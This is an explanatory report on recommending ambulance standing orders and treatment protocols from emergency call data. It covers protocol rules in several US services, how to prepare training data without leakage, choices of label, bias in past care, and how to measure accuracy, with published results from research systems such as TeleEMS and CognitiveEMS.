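# Recommending Standing Orders from Emergency Call Data: Accuracy, Confidence and Clinician Override

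## What standing orders are and where a recommendation would enter the call

A standing order is a treatment instruction that lets an ambulance crew (paramedics or emergency medical technicians) give a drug or carry out a procedure without first contacting a doctor. The ambulance service's medical director, the doctor responsible for its medical care, approves the order in advance. Services group standing orders into written treatment protocols, one for each kind of emergency, such as cardiac chest pain, seizures or severe allergic reactions. The crew normally chooses the protocol after examining the patient.

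A recommender would predict that choice earlier, before anyone has examined the patient. It is a classifier, a program that learns from past calls which protocols crews went on to use. It uses the structured data that the call-taker records while questioning the caller: age, sex, complaint category, time and a short typed description. Its output is a ranked list of protocols or standing orders, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its usefulness would depend on what a standing order permits and who is looking at the screen when the list appears.

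### What a standing order permits

Crews in New York City follow the Regional Emergency Medical Advisory Committee of New York City's *Unified Prehospital Treatment Protocols* (2026), in force since 1 August 2026. The committee defines standing orders as medications and treatments that a crew may use without contacting "online medical control", a certified physician available in real time by radio, telephone or video. Crews may still call for guidance at any time. Other treatments, which the committee lists as "medical control options", require the call. The same drug can fall into both categories. In severe allergic reactions, a paramedic may give up to three doses of epinephrine on standing orders, counting any that earlier responders gave, but needs a physician's agreement for a fourth. A crew that cannot reach a physician may give only what the standing orders cover.

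Permission also depends on who is in the ambulance. The New York chest pain protocol has separate steps for first responders, emergency medical technicians (EMTs) and paramedics, with a stop line after each group's steps. A first responder with the right training may give aspirin. An EMT may help the patient take nitroglycerin, a drug that widens the blood vessels, if the patient already has a prescription for it. Only a paramedic may give nitroglycerin to a patient without a prescription. A recommender that names a protocol is therefore recommending a set of orders, and a given crew may be allowed to carry out only some of them.

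Approval does not always rest with a single doctor. In New York, the advisory committee oversees medical care for the region. In Massachusetts, the state Department of Public Health develops and approves the *Emergency Medical Services Pre-Hospital Statewide Treatment Protocols* (2026), based on the medical literature and the advice of its committees. Local medical directors review any departure from these protocols.

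Crews can legitimately depart from standing orders. The New York committee writes that its protocols "are not intended to be absolute treatment mandates" and that they do not replace judgment and experience. Massachusetts is stricter and allows a crew to deviate only within its training and together with a physician on the line. In both states, a software recommendation cannot be more binding than the protocol it is based on, and the historical records used to train the software will include cases where the crew had good reason to do something else.

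When crews must call a doctor varies by place. Massachusetts crews must call for any procedure outside the standing orders, which can include repeat doses. Under the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Treatment Protocol* (2022), paramedics must call when the patient's presentation leaves the right protocol unclear, and also for a list of conditions that includes stroke, shock and childbirth. These calls seem to be rare, though. In *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* (2020), Rai, Tennyson and Marshall reviewed all 519 recorded calls to one physician group during 2016, some of them about transfers between hospitals, and estimated that crews had sought a doctor in under 1% of responses. The most common reason, in about a third of the calls, was a patient's refusal of transport, and the average call took about three minutes.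 The study covered only one academic centre, but it suggests that a recommender would save little time on calls to doctors, because standing orders have already removed most of them. The case for the software therefore has to rest on better preparation or a better choice of protocol.

### One call from pick-up to treatment

Take an invented case. A woman calls about her husband, who is 58, has chest pain and is sweating.

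The call-taker begins with an open question. As Fraizer explains in an article for emergency dispatchers, the caller's answer to "tell me exactly what happened" determines the complaint category, and the call-taker may not assume a diagnosis. Here the category is easy: chest pain. Often it is less so. A supervisor at a Wisconsin dispatch centre wrote to the IAED Journal about a caller with a recently diagnosed blood clot who felt pain on breathing deeply. The call-taker filed the call under breathing problems. The caller then explained that he or she was not short of breath at all, and the supervisor wondered whether chest pain would have been the better category. A recommender that relies on the category would start from whichever one the call-taker happened to pick. (Dispatchers call their question scripts "protocols" too, and these have nothing to do with the treatment protocols that crews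 follow.)

Next the centre sends a unit. Under Washington State's *Recommended Dispatch Protocols for Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome (ACS)*, chest discomfort in anyone aged 35 or over is enough to send an advanced life support unit, which in practice means paramedics. The crew then receives a summary, or "short report". The vehicle collision card in New Jersey's *EMD Guidecards* (2014) lists its contents as age, sex, location, chief complaint, related symptoms, any medical history, other agencies on their way and any dangers to the crew.

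*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes how paramedics on the way to a call receive updates by radio and on a vehicle terminal, and form a first mental picture of the scene before they see the patient. The New York book sets out a general approach to care in fourteen steps, and treating the patient under the appropriate protocol is the tenth. The earlier steps include a check of the scene, resuscitation if the patient needs it, a first assessment, oxygen where appropriate, vital signs, a history and a physical examination.

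In Los Angeles County, the paramedic forms a "provider impression" from the assessment, and each impression has an assigned protocol. If the paramedic suspects the man's pain comes from his heart, the impression is "Chest Pain – Suspected Cardiac" and the protocol is Cardiac Chest Pain. If the pain seems to come from a muscle or the lining of the lung, the paramedic uses the General Medical protocol, which also covers headaches and flu symptoms. The crew then treats the patient under that protocol and may switch to another if his condition changes.

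A recommender would act near the start of this sequence, once the call-taker has entered a category and a line of text. For the 58-year-old man, it might show "cardiac chest pain protocol, 0.70". If its scores are well calibrated, about 70 in 100 among many suggestions with that score will match the protocol that crews later recorded. A suggestion can match the crew's recorded choice without being the treatment that would have helped the patient most.

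An experienced crew would have reached this suggestion unaided from the words "58, chest pain, sweating". The software would be more useful where the link is less obvious, although those calls are also harder for a classifier. The Massachusetts protocol for heart attacks and related conditions lists breathlessness, fainting, palpitations and general weakness as possible equivalents of chest pain, but a crew called to an older woman who feels weak may not think of a cardiac protocol.

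### Sending help, advising the caller, preparing treatment

Several decisions draw on the same few facts from the caller and are easy to confuse. NAEMSP (2025), the American association of physicians in emergency medical services, divides emergency medical dispatch into call prioritization, unit dispatch and pre-arrival instructions, and does not list preparing a treatment.

Deciding what kind of help to send, and how urgently, is a decision about resources. King County's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*, in Washington State, bases it on the level of care the patient needs and how soon. The county can later compare the dispatch code with what happened to the patient. It counts an "oversend" when a paramedic unit went out unnecessarily and an "undersend" when one should have gone but did not.

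Advice to the caller follows a separate script. For a suspected heart attack, the Washington State instructions are for the patient to rest, take prescribed nitroglycerin within limits, and chew four 81 mg aspirin tablets unless there are signs of a stroke or the patient has already taken aspirin. The caller or patient carries out this advice without a crew present.

The recommender addresses the remaining decision, which is what treatment the crew should be ready to give when it arrives. If the man has followed the call-taker's advice and taken four 81 mg tablets of aspirin, he has already had 324 mg, the dose in the New York crew protocol. The crew needs to know that before it acts on a suggestion to give aspirin. For nitroglycerin, Massachusetts counts doses the patient took before the EMT arrived towards the EMT's maximum of three.

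Most of the published evidence comes from related tasks, such as recognising cardiac arrest over the telephone or ranking patients by severity. Models that do these tasks help with sending the right unit, but their accuracy does not measure how often software would pick the right treatment protocol.

### Who would see the suggestion

The call-taker still has the caller on the line and can ask whether the patient is allergic to aspirin or has taken anything today. But the call-taker cannot see or measure anything, and does not treat patients under standing orders. A message reading "cardiac chest pain protocol" also comes close to a diagnosis, which call-takers are not supposed to assume. If the suggestion goes to the call-taker, its best use is probably to prompt another question, so that the call-taker can pass the answer to the crew.

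The crew on the way can compare the suggestion with the dispatch notes and its own experience, and can radio back for more detail, but it cannot yet check anything about the patient. The practical gain may be modest, because Massachusetts already instructs crews to review the dispatch information and to bring to the patient all the equipment their level of certification requires. The suggestion could still help the crew prepare mentally by rehearsing doses, recalling contraindications and thinking about the destination hospital. A wrong suggestion could also do harm at this stage by biasing the crew's early impression of the case. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians, whose worries included technical reliability, sensitivity to context and professional autonomy. The interviews record what clinicians expect and fear, but do not measure how often a suggestion would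 mislead a crew.

Once crew members are with the patient, they can take his blood pressure, record his heart's electrical activity, look at his medicine bottles and ask him where it hurts. This gives them better evidence than the recommendation was based on. The recommendation might still serve as a second opinion for a crew inclined to think the pain is muscular, provided the crew remembers that it came from a telephone description and hasn't been updated since.

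The recommendation can add the most during the journey, but that is also when the people reading it are least able to check it.

### What the call data cannot show

The table lists the main steps of the New York chest pain protocol, the general rules that apply to them, and what a crew must know before each step.

| Step | What the crew must know first | How the crew finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Place the patient in a comfortable position | That he has chest pain | The call is enough |
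| Oxygen | Oxygen saturation below 92%, no reading available, or signs of respiratory distress | Fingertip sensor and examination |
| Aspirin, 324 mg | No known hypersensitivity to aspirin | Asking the patient or family |
| Nitroglycerin, 0.4 mg every 5 minutes as needed | Systolic (upper) blood pressure above 120, and no erectile dysfunction medicine in the past 72 hours | Blood pressure cuff, and asking |
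| Transport to a specialist heart attack centre | A particular change, ST elevation, in at least two neighbouring leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG) | 12-lead ECG, then consultation with a physician |

Only the first row requires no information beyond the call. A caller could in principle report the allergy and the medicines, but the New Jersey short report has no separate entry for either, and a patient may not want to mention erectile dysfunction drugs when a relative is making the call. An ECG isn't available until the crew arrives, and in nearly every home neither is a reliable blood pressure reading.

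The missing facts can reverse an order. In the fourth row, nitroglycerin and sexually enhancing medicines both lower blood pressure, and together they can lower it dangerously. The blood pressure cut-off for giving nitroglycerin also differs between services. Under Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Cardiac Chest Pain* (2024), paramedics withhold it if the patient's systolic pressure is below 100 or the patient has taken a sexually enhancing medicine within 48 hours. If the man's pressure is 110, a Los Angeles paramedic may be allowed to give the drug when a New York paramedic treating the same complaint is not.

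So the 0.70 belongs to the protocol and not to any single order inside it. For nitroglycerin the relevant quantity is

P(protocol right and nitroglycerin allowed) = P(protocol right) × P(nitroglycerin allowed, given that the protocol is right).

Suppose the software assigns a probability of 0.70 to the cardiac chest pain protocol and, for illustration, that 80% of patients who belong under that protocol also meet its conditions for nitroglycerin. The probability that a patient belongs under the protocol and meets those conditions is then 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. Displaying "give nitroglycerin, 0.70" would therefore overstate the case for the drug, while "cardiac chest pain protocol, 0.70" leaves the crew to check the conditions. Massachusetts notes on its own protocol that not every patient with chest pain should get aspirin, nitrates and oxygen, and asks crews to weigh the nature of the symptoms,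 age, cardiac risk factors and medical history. Structured call data cover age and some of the symptoms, but usually little of the rest.

### Use in 2026

Published accounts of an ambulance service using such a recommender in 2026 are hard to find. This is weak evidence that no service uses one, since a service could be testing one without announcing it, but it is consistent with other reports. Hou and colleagues write that the integration of AI into emergency medical services "remains limited", and the trade publication EMS1 places most services at the stage of rule-based automation, in which programs follow fixed logic and do not learn from data. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) presents TeleEMS, which is probably the nearest research system. TeleEMS runs on phones, smart glasses and desktop computers, and serves bystanders, dispatchers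 and crews on the way. It combines live video with sound, so it has some visual information about the patient, which a recommender working from typed call records would lack.

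## Preparing historical dispatch records for training

A recommender learns from past calls, which its builders first turn into a training table with one row per call. Each row contains the inputs, which are what the software would have known when it made its suggestion, and a label, which is the answer it should have given. A confidence score of 0.70 is an estimated 70% chance that the suggestion matches the label, so its meaning depends on how the label is defined. The choice of inputs affects whether accuracy measured on old calls will hold on new ones.

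### Freezing the inputs

Suppose that, in the call about the 58-year-old man with chest pain, the call-taker has entered the chest pain category, the patient's age and sex, and the words "chest pain, sweating" by 14:03, when the recommender would make its suggestion. At 14:05 his wife says that he has taken aspirin, and the call-taker adds it. The crew reaches him at 14:12, and a paramedic later sees his driving licence and corrects his age to 59. The label in his row of the table may come from later information, but the rest of the row should contain what was on the screen at 14:03, with the wrong age and without the aspirin, because that is the kind of information the recommender will get on a live call.

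Builders can do this only if the dispatch system keeps every version of a field with a timestamp. If it keeps only the latest value, the 14:03 version cannot be recovered. In that case, the service can leave out the fields that staff tend to edit, or start saving a copy of each call at the moment of the suggestion and wait until it has enough copies to train on.

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information from after the moment it would make a recommendation. A model trained with leakage looks accurate on old calls but does worse on live ones, where the later information does not exist yet.

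Sensible data cleaning can cause leakage. In *Information Extraction from Patient Care Reports for Intelligent Emergency Medical Services*, Kim, Guo and colleagues analysed 35,926 crew reports written between 2017 and 2020 at one urban ambulance agency. The chief complaint was missing from 37.7% of them. The team recovered 79% of the missing complaints from the crews' written narratives, leaving only 8% of reports without one. This suited their purpose of studying care after the event. But crews write the narrative after the call, so a recommender trained on the recovered complaints would learn from information it won't have during a live call.

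Even the original chief complaint field would be a poor input here, because it records what the crew learned on arrival. The call type is the reason for the call that dispatch passed on. It is less detailed, with 38 call types in the dataset compared with 123 chief complaints, and some call types are very vague. For example, call-takers use "sick person" when they cannot get anything more specific from the caller, and these calls led to several different groups of complaints, including breathing problems and altered mental state. The recommender has to train on these vague call types because it will receive them in use.

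One call can also produce several reports. If a fire engine reaches the man first and its crew gives him aspirin, the ambulance crew's report may not show any aspirin. Two rows would then have the same inputs but different labels. Builders should combine reports that share an incident number, but first check how many patients there were, because people hurt in the same car crash can need different protocols.

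### What the national dataset contains

The National Emergency Medical Services Information System (NEMSIS) is the largest American source of such records. According to Maine EMS's *MEFIRS Guidebook* (2024), NEMSIS maintains the national standard for documenting ambulance care, and states and territories voluntarily submit their records to its repository.

NEMSIS's *Requisite National Elements* (2019) lists 142 elements for each patient care report under version 3.5 of the standard. The ones closest to a recommender's needs are:

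| What the builder needs | Element name in the 2019 list | Number | Can the crew leave it without a real value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint category | Complaint Reported by Dispatch | eDispatch.01 | No |
| Age | Age, with a separate element for Age Units | ePatient.15 and .16 | Yes |
| Sex | Gender | ePatient.13 | Yes |
| Protocol | Protocols Used | eProtocols.01 | Yes |

Field names and permitted values change between versions, so builders should match fields by number and check their values against the dictionary for the version in which each record was written. Los Angeles County EMS Agency's *LAC-EMS NEMSIS 3.5.0 Data Dictionary*, for example, calls eDispatch.01 "Dispatch Reason". Version 3.5.1 left the protocol section unchanged but added dispatch reasons, including "Intoxicated Subject" and "Active Shooter" (NEMSIS, 2024). A call about a drunk man may therefore have a different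 code after a service updates to 3.5.1.

The national NEMSIS list lacks two things that a recommender needs. It has no element for the caller's own words or the call-taker's typed description, so builders who want that text must get it from the dispatch centre and join it to the crew's report. It also does not record when the complaint was entered. Its time elements cover the call and the unit's movements, such as when it set off and when it reached the patient, so NEMSIS alone cannot show whether a complaint was entered at 14:03 or in an edit an hour later.

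### Four possible labels

A builder could take the label from the crew's first impression of the problem, the drugs it gives, or a step in between, or could ask doctors to assign one afterwards.

Suppose the 58-year-old man lives in New York. The paramedic follows the cardiac chest pain protocol and records a 12-lead ECG. The man has already taken a full dose of aspirin, and his systolic pressure is 110, too low for nitroglycerin under the New York rules. His chest hurts when the paramedic presses on it, so she suspects a muscular cause, but she stays with the cardiac protocol to be safe. The hospital later finds a blood clot in his lung.

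| Label | Where it comes from | Value for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol the crew recorded | Protocols Used | Cardiac chest pain |
| Treatments given | Medication and procedure elements | An ECG, and no drugs from this crew |
| The crew's diagnosis | Provider's Primary Impression | Muscular chest pain |
| A panel's judgement of what he needed | Doctors reviewing the report and hospital diagnosis | Care for a clot in the lung |

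All four are accurate accounts of the same call.

**The recorded protocol** is the closest match to what the recommender displays, and services already collect it. Some reports will have no protocol, and others may have more than one, so the builder has to decide whether to keep the first, the main one or all of them. Kim and colleagues found it hard to tell from their reports which protocols crews had followed, and had to look at the treatments. In one example, the crew gave oxygen at 07:31, started heart monitoring at 07:37, put in an intravenous line at 07:43 and gave naloxone, which reverses opioids, at 07:53. Kim and colleagues concluded that the crew had followed the drug overdose protocol. A service with an unreliable protocol field could also infer protocols from treatments, but its labels would then be informed guesses.

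**Treatments given** are closer to individual standing orders, but they depend on facts the call does not contain, such as the patient's blood pressure. They are also easy to misread. Under the NEMSIS 3.5.1 data dictionary, crews should record aspirin taken before their arrival by entering it as the medication and attaching the value "Medication Already Taken". A program that reads only the drug name will count that as a dose the crew gave. A program that also reads the values "Medication Allergy", "Refused" and "Order Criteria Not Met" can distinguish a drug that the crew considered and withheld from one that nobody considered.

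Not every patient with a condition receives a standard treatment for it. In Kim and colleagues' data, crews gave nebuliser therapy, a standard first treatment for asthma, to 63% of patients they judged to have asthma. Some of the others may have had mild attacks or used their own inhalers. A model trained on treatments would learn the 63% rate but not the reasons for it.

**The crew's diagnosis** will often lead to the same suggestion as the recorded protocol. In Los Angeles County the two are almost the same label, since each provider impression has an assigned protocol. Elsewhere they can differ, as with the cautious paramedic in New York. Crews also record several impressions for one patient. Kim and colleagues found that altered mental status accompanied diabetic low blood sugar 51% of the time, so a builder who keeps only one impression might keep the less useful one.

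**A panel's judgement** comes nearest to what most people would want the software to predict, but it depends on what the panel is asked. The doctors may well choose the cardiac protocol if asked what the crew should have done with what it knew at the time, but they will think of the clot if asked what the man needed. The builder has to pick one question and write it down before the review starts. Panels are also slow. If two doctors spend five minutes each on a call, 1,000 calls take about 167 hours of their time. That is practical for a test sample but hardly so for a training set of hundreds of thousands of calls.

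Another model can produce the labels instead, which takes less work. Stratman, Boutilier and Albert (2025), in *Ambulance Allocation for Patient-Centered Care*, did this for a related question, whether a patient could safely avoid the emergency department. They trained a first model on everything in the crew's report to identify which patients crews had treated at home or taken elsewhere. They then set its threshold so that about 16% of patients counted as eligible, in line with a 2013 government estimate. A second model was trained to predict the first model's output using only information from the telephone stage. Limiting the inputs this way is good practice. However, the labels are still based on past decisions, and the second model's score measures its agreement with the first model.

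The recorded protocol is the best training label for this kind of recommender because it provides enough examples to learn from. A panel should also review a sample of the calls kept back for testing, to show how often the recorded protocol was a poor guide to what the patient needed.

### What past practice teaches

A model trained on recorded protocols or treatments learns to predict what crews did. It cannot distinguish their mistakes from correct decisions or detect whether they treated one group of patients worse than another.

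Suppose crews attended 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally painful injuries, and gave pain relief to 600 of the men and 450 of the women. A classifier trained on these records, with sex as an input, will score pain relief at about 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women. Both scores are well calibrated, because they match how often crews gave pain relief. But if the software shows a suggestion only when the score is above 0.50, it will suggest pain relief for every man and no woman, which widens a gap of 15 percentage points in past care to 100 points in the suggestions crews see.

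An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem because it uses the same labels. Software that predicted the crews' habits would score well even though it was wrong about what the women needed.

If crews often missed heart attacks in older women whose only symptom was weakness, their reports will list a general medical protocol for those patients. The recommender will learn to suggest that protocol and repeat the oversight it was supposed to prevent.

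Removing a field from the inputs is only a partial remedy. Removing sex would close the gap in the example, but sex is medically relevant to some protocols, such as those for childbirth. The structured call data in this report do not include race, but the model may still learn differences between groups if builders add the call's address or language.

A better first step is to measure the gap before training. NEMSIS has elements for race, gender, home ZIP code and pain score, so a service can compare how often each group received pain relief at the same pain score. This comparison is imperfect because a crew that doubts a patient's pain may also fail to ask for a score. The panel's sample helps if it includes enough patients from each group and the doctors cannot see what the crew decided. If the doctors find that one group needed a treatment more often than it received it, the service should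 correct those labels or keep that suggestion out of the system.

### How TeleEMS made its pre-arrival data

*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* describes TeleEMS, a research system designed to predict protocols, drugs, doses and procedures before a crew arrives. Its developers had no dataset recorded at that stage, so they made one from the 2023 NEMSIS records.

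The researchers started with more than 50 million records. From each they took the primary and secondary symptoms and six vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, breathing rate, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood glucose. They then removed records with incomplete symptom or vital sign fields, which left about 95,000, or fewer than one in 500. They split these 3:1:1 into sets for training, validation (choosing between versions of a model) and testing, with about 19,000 in the test set.

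The researchers deleted information from the records to imitate what is known before responders arrive. They kept the primary symptoms because a bystander can often see or report them, and dropped the secondary ones because those may need confirmation at the scene. The only vital sign they kept was heart rate, which software can estimate from small colour changes in a face on video.

NEMSIS has no video or sound, so the team built a small test set that included both. They matched heart rate readings to 42 face videos from a public dataset and wrote a conversation around each patient's symptoms, which gave 40 distinct conversations. Four volunteers read these aloud into three microphones, producing 480 recordings.

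Despite the careful construction, the symptoms come from what a crew charted after meeting the patient, not from the call. The rule keeps primary symptoms, and one of the team's examples is "ards" (acute respiratory distress syndrome), a hospital diagnosis that very few callers would name. It discards secondary symptoms such as nausea and vomiting, which any caller could report.

Real descriptions are also far messier. Kim and colleagues counted 12,079 different wordings of the chief complaint in the one agency they studied, including "sob" for shortness of breath and a patient's statement that it felt as if someone were stabbing them in the chest. Crews wrote these down, and a call-taker typing during the call might add others. The TeleEMS conversations add everyday speech, but the symptoms in them still come from the crews' charts.

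A more serious form of leakage occurs because the same crew enters the symptom and the protocol in the same report. A paramedic who has decided on the cardiac protocol is likely to chart chest pain as the primary symptom, even if the caller mainly complained of breathlessness. The input then partly reflects the label, so the link between them looks stronger than it would on a live call. This affects all the reported accuracy figures for charted symptoms, which appear in the next section.

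The selection of records could also distort the results. If a complete record had to include all six vital signs, it had to include both exhaled carbon dioxide and blood glucose. Crews have more reason to measure both in a patient who is confused or struggling to breathe than in one with a sprained ankle. This requirement would also exclude most patients who refused care and most calls from agencies that keep less complete records. The remaining 95,000 calls may therefore have a different mix of protocols from the original 50 million. They could be easier to classify, because good documentation tends to be consistent, or harder, because sick patients often have several problems at once. Comparing the protocols, ages and agencies of the kept and discarded records would show how much the two groups differ.

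A recommender that uses only structured call data can avoid most of this loss. It does not use blood glucose readings, for example, so its builders have no reason to discard a call that lacks one.

### Missing ages, rare protocols and local names

Crews fill in missing details such as age and sex later, so a table built from their reports has far fewer gaps than live calls will have. A passer-by who reports a man lying in the street may not know his age, but the crew's report will probably include it by the end of the call. Builders should use the age as it stood at the moment of the suggestion and treat "unknown" as its own value. Deleting incomplete rows would remove many calls made by strangers, and those patients may differ from patients whose families call. Builders should also look for missing values that don't appear blank. Under NEMSIS, software should fill an empty field with "Not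 Recorded", which is different from "Not Applicable".

An age recorded in the wrong unit can do more harm than a missing age. Kim and colleagues corrected 176 reports in which the narrative gave an adult's age in hours, weeks or months. One narrative gave the age of a patient who was talking to the fire crew as 77 days. Most of their checks used the patient's weight or other details from the narrative, which a recommender would not have during the call. They also treated any age above 23 months as a probable mistake for years, since people rarely give an older child's age in months, and this check would still work during a call. The live system must apply the same corrections as the training table, or the model will receive kinds of errors that were absent from its training data.

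Rare protocols provide few examples for training and testing. If a protocol applies to one call in 5,000, a dataset the size of Kim and colleagues' would contain about seven examples. With a 3:1:1 division, about four would go to training and one or two to testing, which is too few to teach the pattern or to measure whether the model has learned it. Builders can combine data from several agencies, or group related protocols under a broader heading if that suggestion would still be useful to a crew. They can also give rare protocols more weight in training, though this distorts the confidence scores. They should avoid removing rare protocols from the test set, because crews will still meet those patients and the test should count each one as a case that the recommender could not get right.

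Protocol names are hard to compare when records from several agencies are combined. NEMSIS's *National EMS Data Elements* (2019) has one element for the protocols that a state permits and another for those that each agency uses. The second helps show whether an agency that never records a certain protocol has that protocol at all. Protocols with similar names can also contain different orders. For example, the chest pain protocols in New York and Los Angeles County set different blood pressure limits for nitroglycerin. A builder can reasonably merge these two protocols if the model predicts protocols, but needs to keep them separate if it predicts nitroglycerin.

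A medical director should approve the list that matches one agency's terms to another's. Each dispatch record should keep the agency's original term and the protocol version in force on the day of the call, because without them nobody can undo a bad match later.

### Dividing the calls for training and testing

Randomly splitting dispatch records into training and test sets by row makes test results look too good, because related records can end up in both sets. A fire engine and an ambulance may each file a report on the same response, and one patient may call every month with the same complaint. Each agency's habits of wording and coding will also appear in both sets, so the model can score better by learning them.

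Dividing the records by date is closer to how a service would use the software, because the service would train it on past calls and use it on future ones. Stratman and colleagues trained their telephone-stage model on responses from September and October 2021, in a dataset that ran to December. Four months of data can't cover a full year of seasonal illness. A longer period is better, but older records may follow different conventions. In Kim and colleagues' data, the reports from 2017 and 2018 put drugs and procedures in one column, and those from 2019 and 2020 used two. Dividing by date shows how much such changes affect accuracy, which a random division hides by mixing the years together. It also tests how the model handles changes in the mix of cases.

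Splitting one agency's records by date gives little evidence of how a model will perform at other agencies. To test that, the builders have to keep whole agencies out of training. A regional vendor with records from ten services, for example, could train on calls from eight of them up to the end of 2024, then test separately on 2025 calls from those eight and from the other two. The first result estimates performance for existing customers. A new customer should ask for the second, which will probably be lower.

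The cut-off dates should also depend on when the protocols changed. New York's current protocols took effect on 1 August 2026, so a test on earlier calls measures agreement with rules that crews no longer follow. Calls from after a recommender's launch need separate treatment because the protocol a crew records may reflect the recommender's suggestion.

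## How accurate the suggestions are and how to measure it

To measure a recommender's accuracy, builders run it on calls kept out of training and compare its suggestions with the labels. In the best published tests, the protocol the crew recorded was the top suggestion in roughly three out of four cases and among the top three in about nine out of ten. However, those tests used crews' reports as input rather than what a call-taker had typed. An overall accuracy rate also counts a common, harmless mix-up the same as a rare, dangerous one, so a medical director needs other measures as well.

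### How a classifier scores each protocol

A simple classifier adds up points for each protocol. Training sets how many points each input adds, and an input adds more if crews often used that protocol when it was present. For the 58-year-old man with chest pain, the cardiac chest pain protocol might start at −0.3 points, because most calls are not cardiac. It then gains 2.2 points for the complaint category, 0.6 for the word "sweating", 0.4 for his age and 0.1 for his sex, for a total of 3.0. Suppose the other totals are 1.7 for the general medical protocol, 0.9 for the breathing difficulty protocol and −0.4 for a single "anything else" class.

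The program then converts the points into scores between 0 and 1:

score for a protocol = e^(its points) ÷ the sum of e^(points) over all protocols,

where e is about 2.718. The four values of e^(points) are 20.09, 5.47, 2.46 and 0.67, which add up to 28.69. Dividing each by that total gives 0.70 for cardiac chest pain, 0.19 for general medical, 0.09 for breathing difficulty and 0.02 for anything else. Sorted from highest to lowest, these are the ranked list that the crew would see.

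Decision trees and neural networks calculate the points in more complicated ways. They can learn, for example, that sweating matters more with chest pain than with a fever. Some systems score every protocol separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. This suits services whose crews sometimes record two protocols for one patient.

### Counting right and wrong suggestions

Top-k accuracy is the share of test calls in which the recorded protocol is among the k highest-ranked suggestions. If the crew recorded the general medical protocol and the system ranked it second or third, the call counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3. A longer list cannot lower the figure, but it gives the crew more to read and less guidance.

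Unlike top-k accuracy, a confusion table shows which protocols the software mixes up. It counts the calls with each combination of recorded and suggested protocol. The invented example below covers 1,000 calls at a service with only three protocols.

| Protocol the crew recorded | Cardiac chest pain suggested | General medical suggested | Severe allergic reaction suggested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
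| Cardiac chest pain | 160 (correct) | 40 (dangerous) | 0 | 200 |
| General medical | 90 (mostly harmless) | 688 (correct) | 2 (mostly harmless) | 780 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 | 14 (dangerous) | 6 (correct) | 20 |

In the 90 mostly harmless cases, the crew arrives ready to record an ECG and finds someone with a pulled muscle. In the 40 dangerous ones, the crew expects a minor problem and finds a possible heart attack. In the 14 below them, the crew may not have epinephrine ready for a patient who needs it within minutes. Deciding which mix-ups are dangerous takes medical judgement, so the medical director should do it for each pair of protocols before anyone sees the test results.

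Top-1 accuracy here is 85.4% (854 out of 1,000). Of the 146 errors, 54 are dangerous. Another program could have the same accuracy with 20 dangerous errors or 120.

Two further measures apply to one protocol at a time. Sensitivity is the share of patients with that recorded protocol for whom the software suggested it. For cardiac chest pain, this was 160 of 200, or 0.80. Positive predictive value is the share of suggestions for that protocol that were right, which was 160 of 250, or 0.64. A crew on its way to a patient cares most about predictive value, because the suggestion is already on the screen, while a medical director worried about missed heart attacks will look at sensitivity.

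The F1 score combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + predictive value).

The F1 score for cardiac chest pain is 0.71. For a whole set of protocols, researchers report F1 in two ways. Micro F1 pools the counts from all protocols before applying the formula, so common protocols affect it most. When each call has one recorded protocol and one suggestion, micro F1 equals top-1 accuracy, which is 0.854 here. Macro F1 is the plain average of the protocols' separate F1 scores. Here those are 0.71, 0.90 and 0.43, which average 0.68. The allergic reaction protocol accounts for only 20 calls, but it lowers the macro score because the software found just six of them.

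A test also needs a baseline. In this example, a program that suggested the general medical protocol for every call would reach a top-1 accuracy of 78.0%, but its macro F1 would be only 0.29, and it would never warn of a heart attack or an allergic reaction.

### Results for predicting the crew's protocol

Researchers have published results on how well two systems, TeleEMS and CognitiveEMS, predict the protocol that crews recorded. TeleEMS takes symptoms from crews' charts. CognitiveEMS, the older of the two, assists crews who are already with the patient and wear smart glasses. In *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services*, Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues (2024) trained and tested the CognitiveEMS protocol model on 4,417 patient care reports from one urban ambulance agency, with 43 protocols.

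| System and input | Test cases | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleEMS, all charted symptoms | About 19,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| TeleEMS, primary symptoms only | About 19,000 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| TeleEMS, heart rate only | About 19,000 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| TeleEMS, primary symptoms of the patients matched to videos | 42 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| TeleEMS, synthetic conversations about the same patients | 42 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
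| CognitiveEMS, crews' written reports | Average of three test sets | 0.765 | 0.904 | Not given |

The heart rate row is the most useful baseline in the table. A pulse of 95 is compatible with almost any protocol, yet a model given only heart rate still placed the right protocol in its top three 64% of the time, probably by ranking the most common protocols first. The primary symptoms raised that figure to 88%, and this 24-point gain is a fairer measure of what the symptoms contribute than the 88% alone.

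Removing the secondary symptoms lowered TeleEMS's top-1 accuracy by six points. The drop in the small test, from 0.67 to 0.60, looks similar but reflects only three patients (25 correct out of 42 instead of 28). The 95% confidence interval for 25 out of 42 runs from about 44% to 73%.

Some of that fall may occur because the model has to find the symptoms among ordinary talk in a conversation. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* also reports tests on transcripts of the recorded conversations. Top-3 accuracy was 0.75 at best without any clean-up of the transcript, and rose to 0.89 when a language model first picked out the symptoms and wrote them in standard terms. A call-taker who types "chest pain, sweating" has already done this work, so a recommender that reads the typed line may avoid much of the loss, but it would depend on the call-taker having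 picked out the right words.

All the TeleEMS figures are probably higher than a live service would get, because a crew that charts the symptom and the protocol in the same report tends to make them agree. The problem is worse for CognitiveEMS, because the reports it learned from describe the treatments as well as the patient, and a mention of nitroglycerin and a 12-lead ECG largely reveals the protocol. Its top-1 accuracy of 76.5% therefore measures how well software can name the protocol from a report on a finished case.

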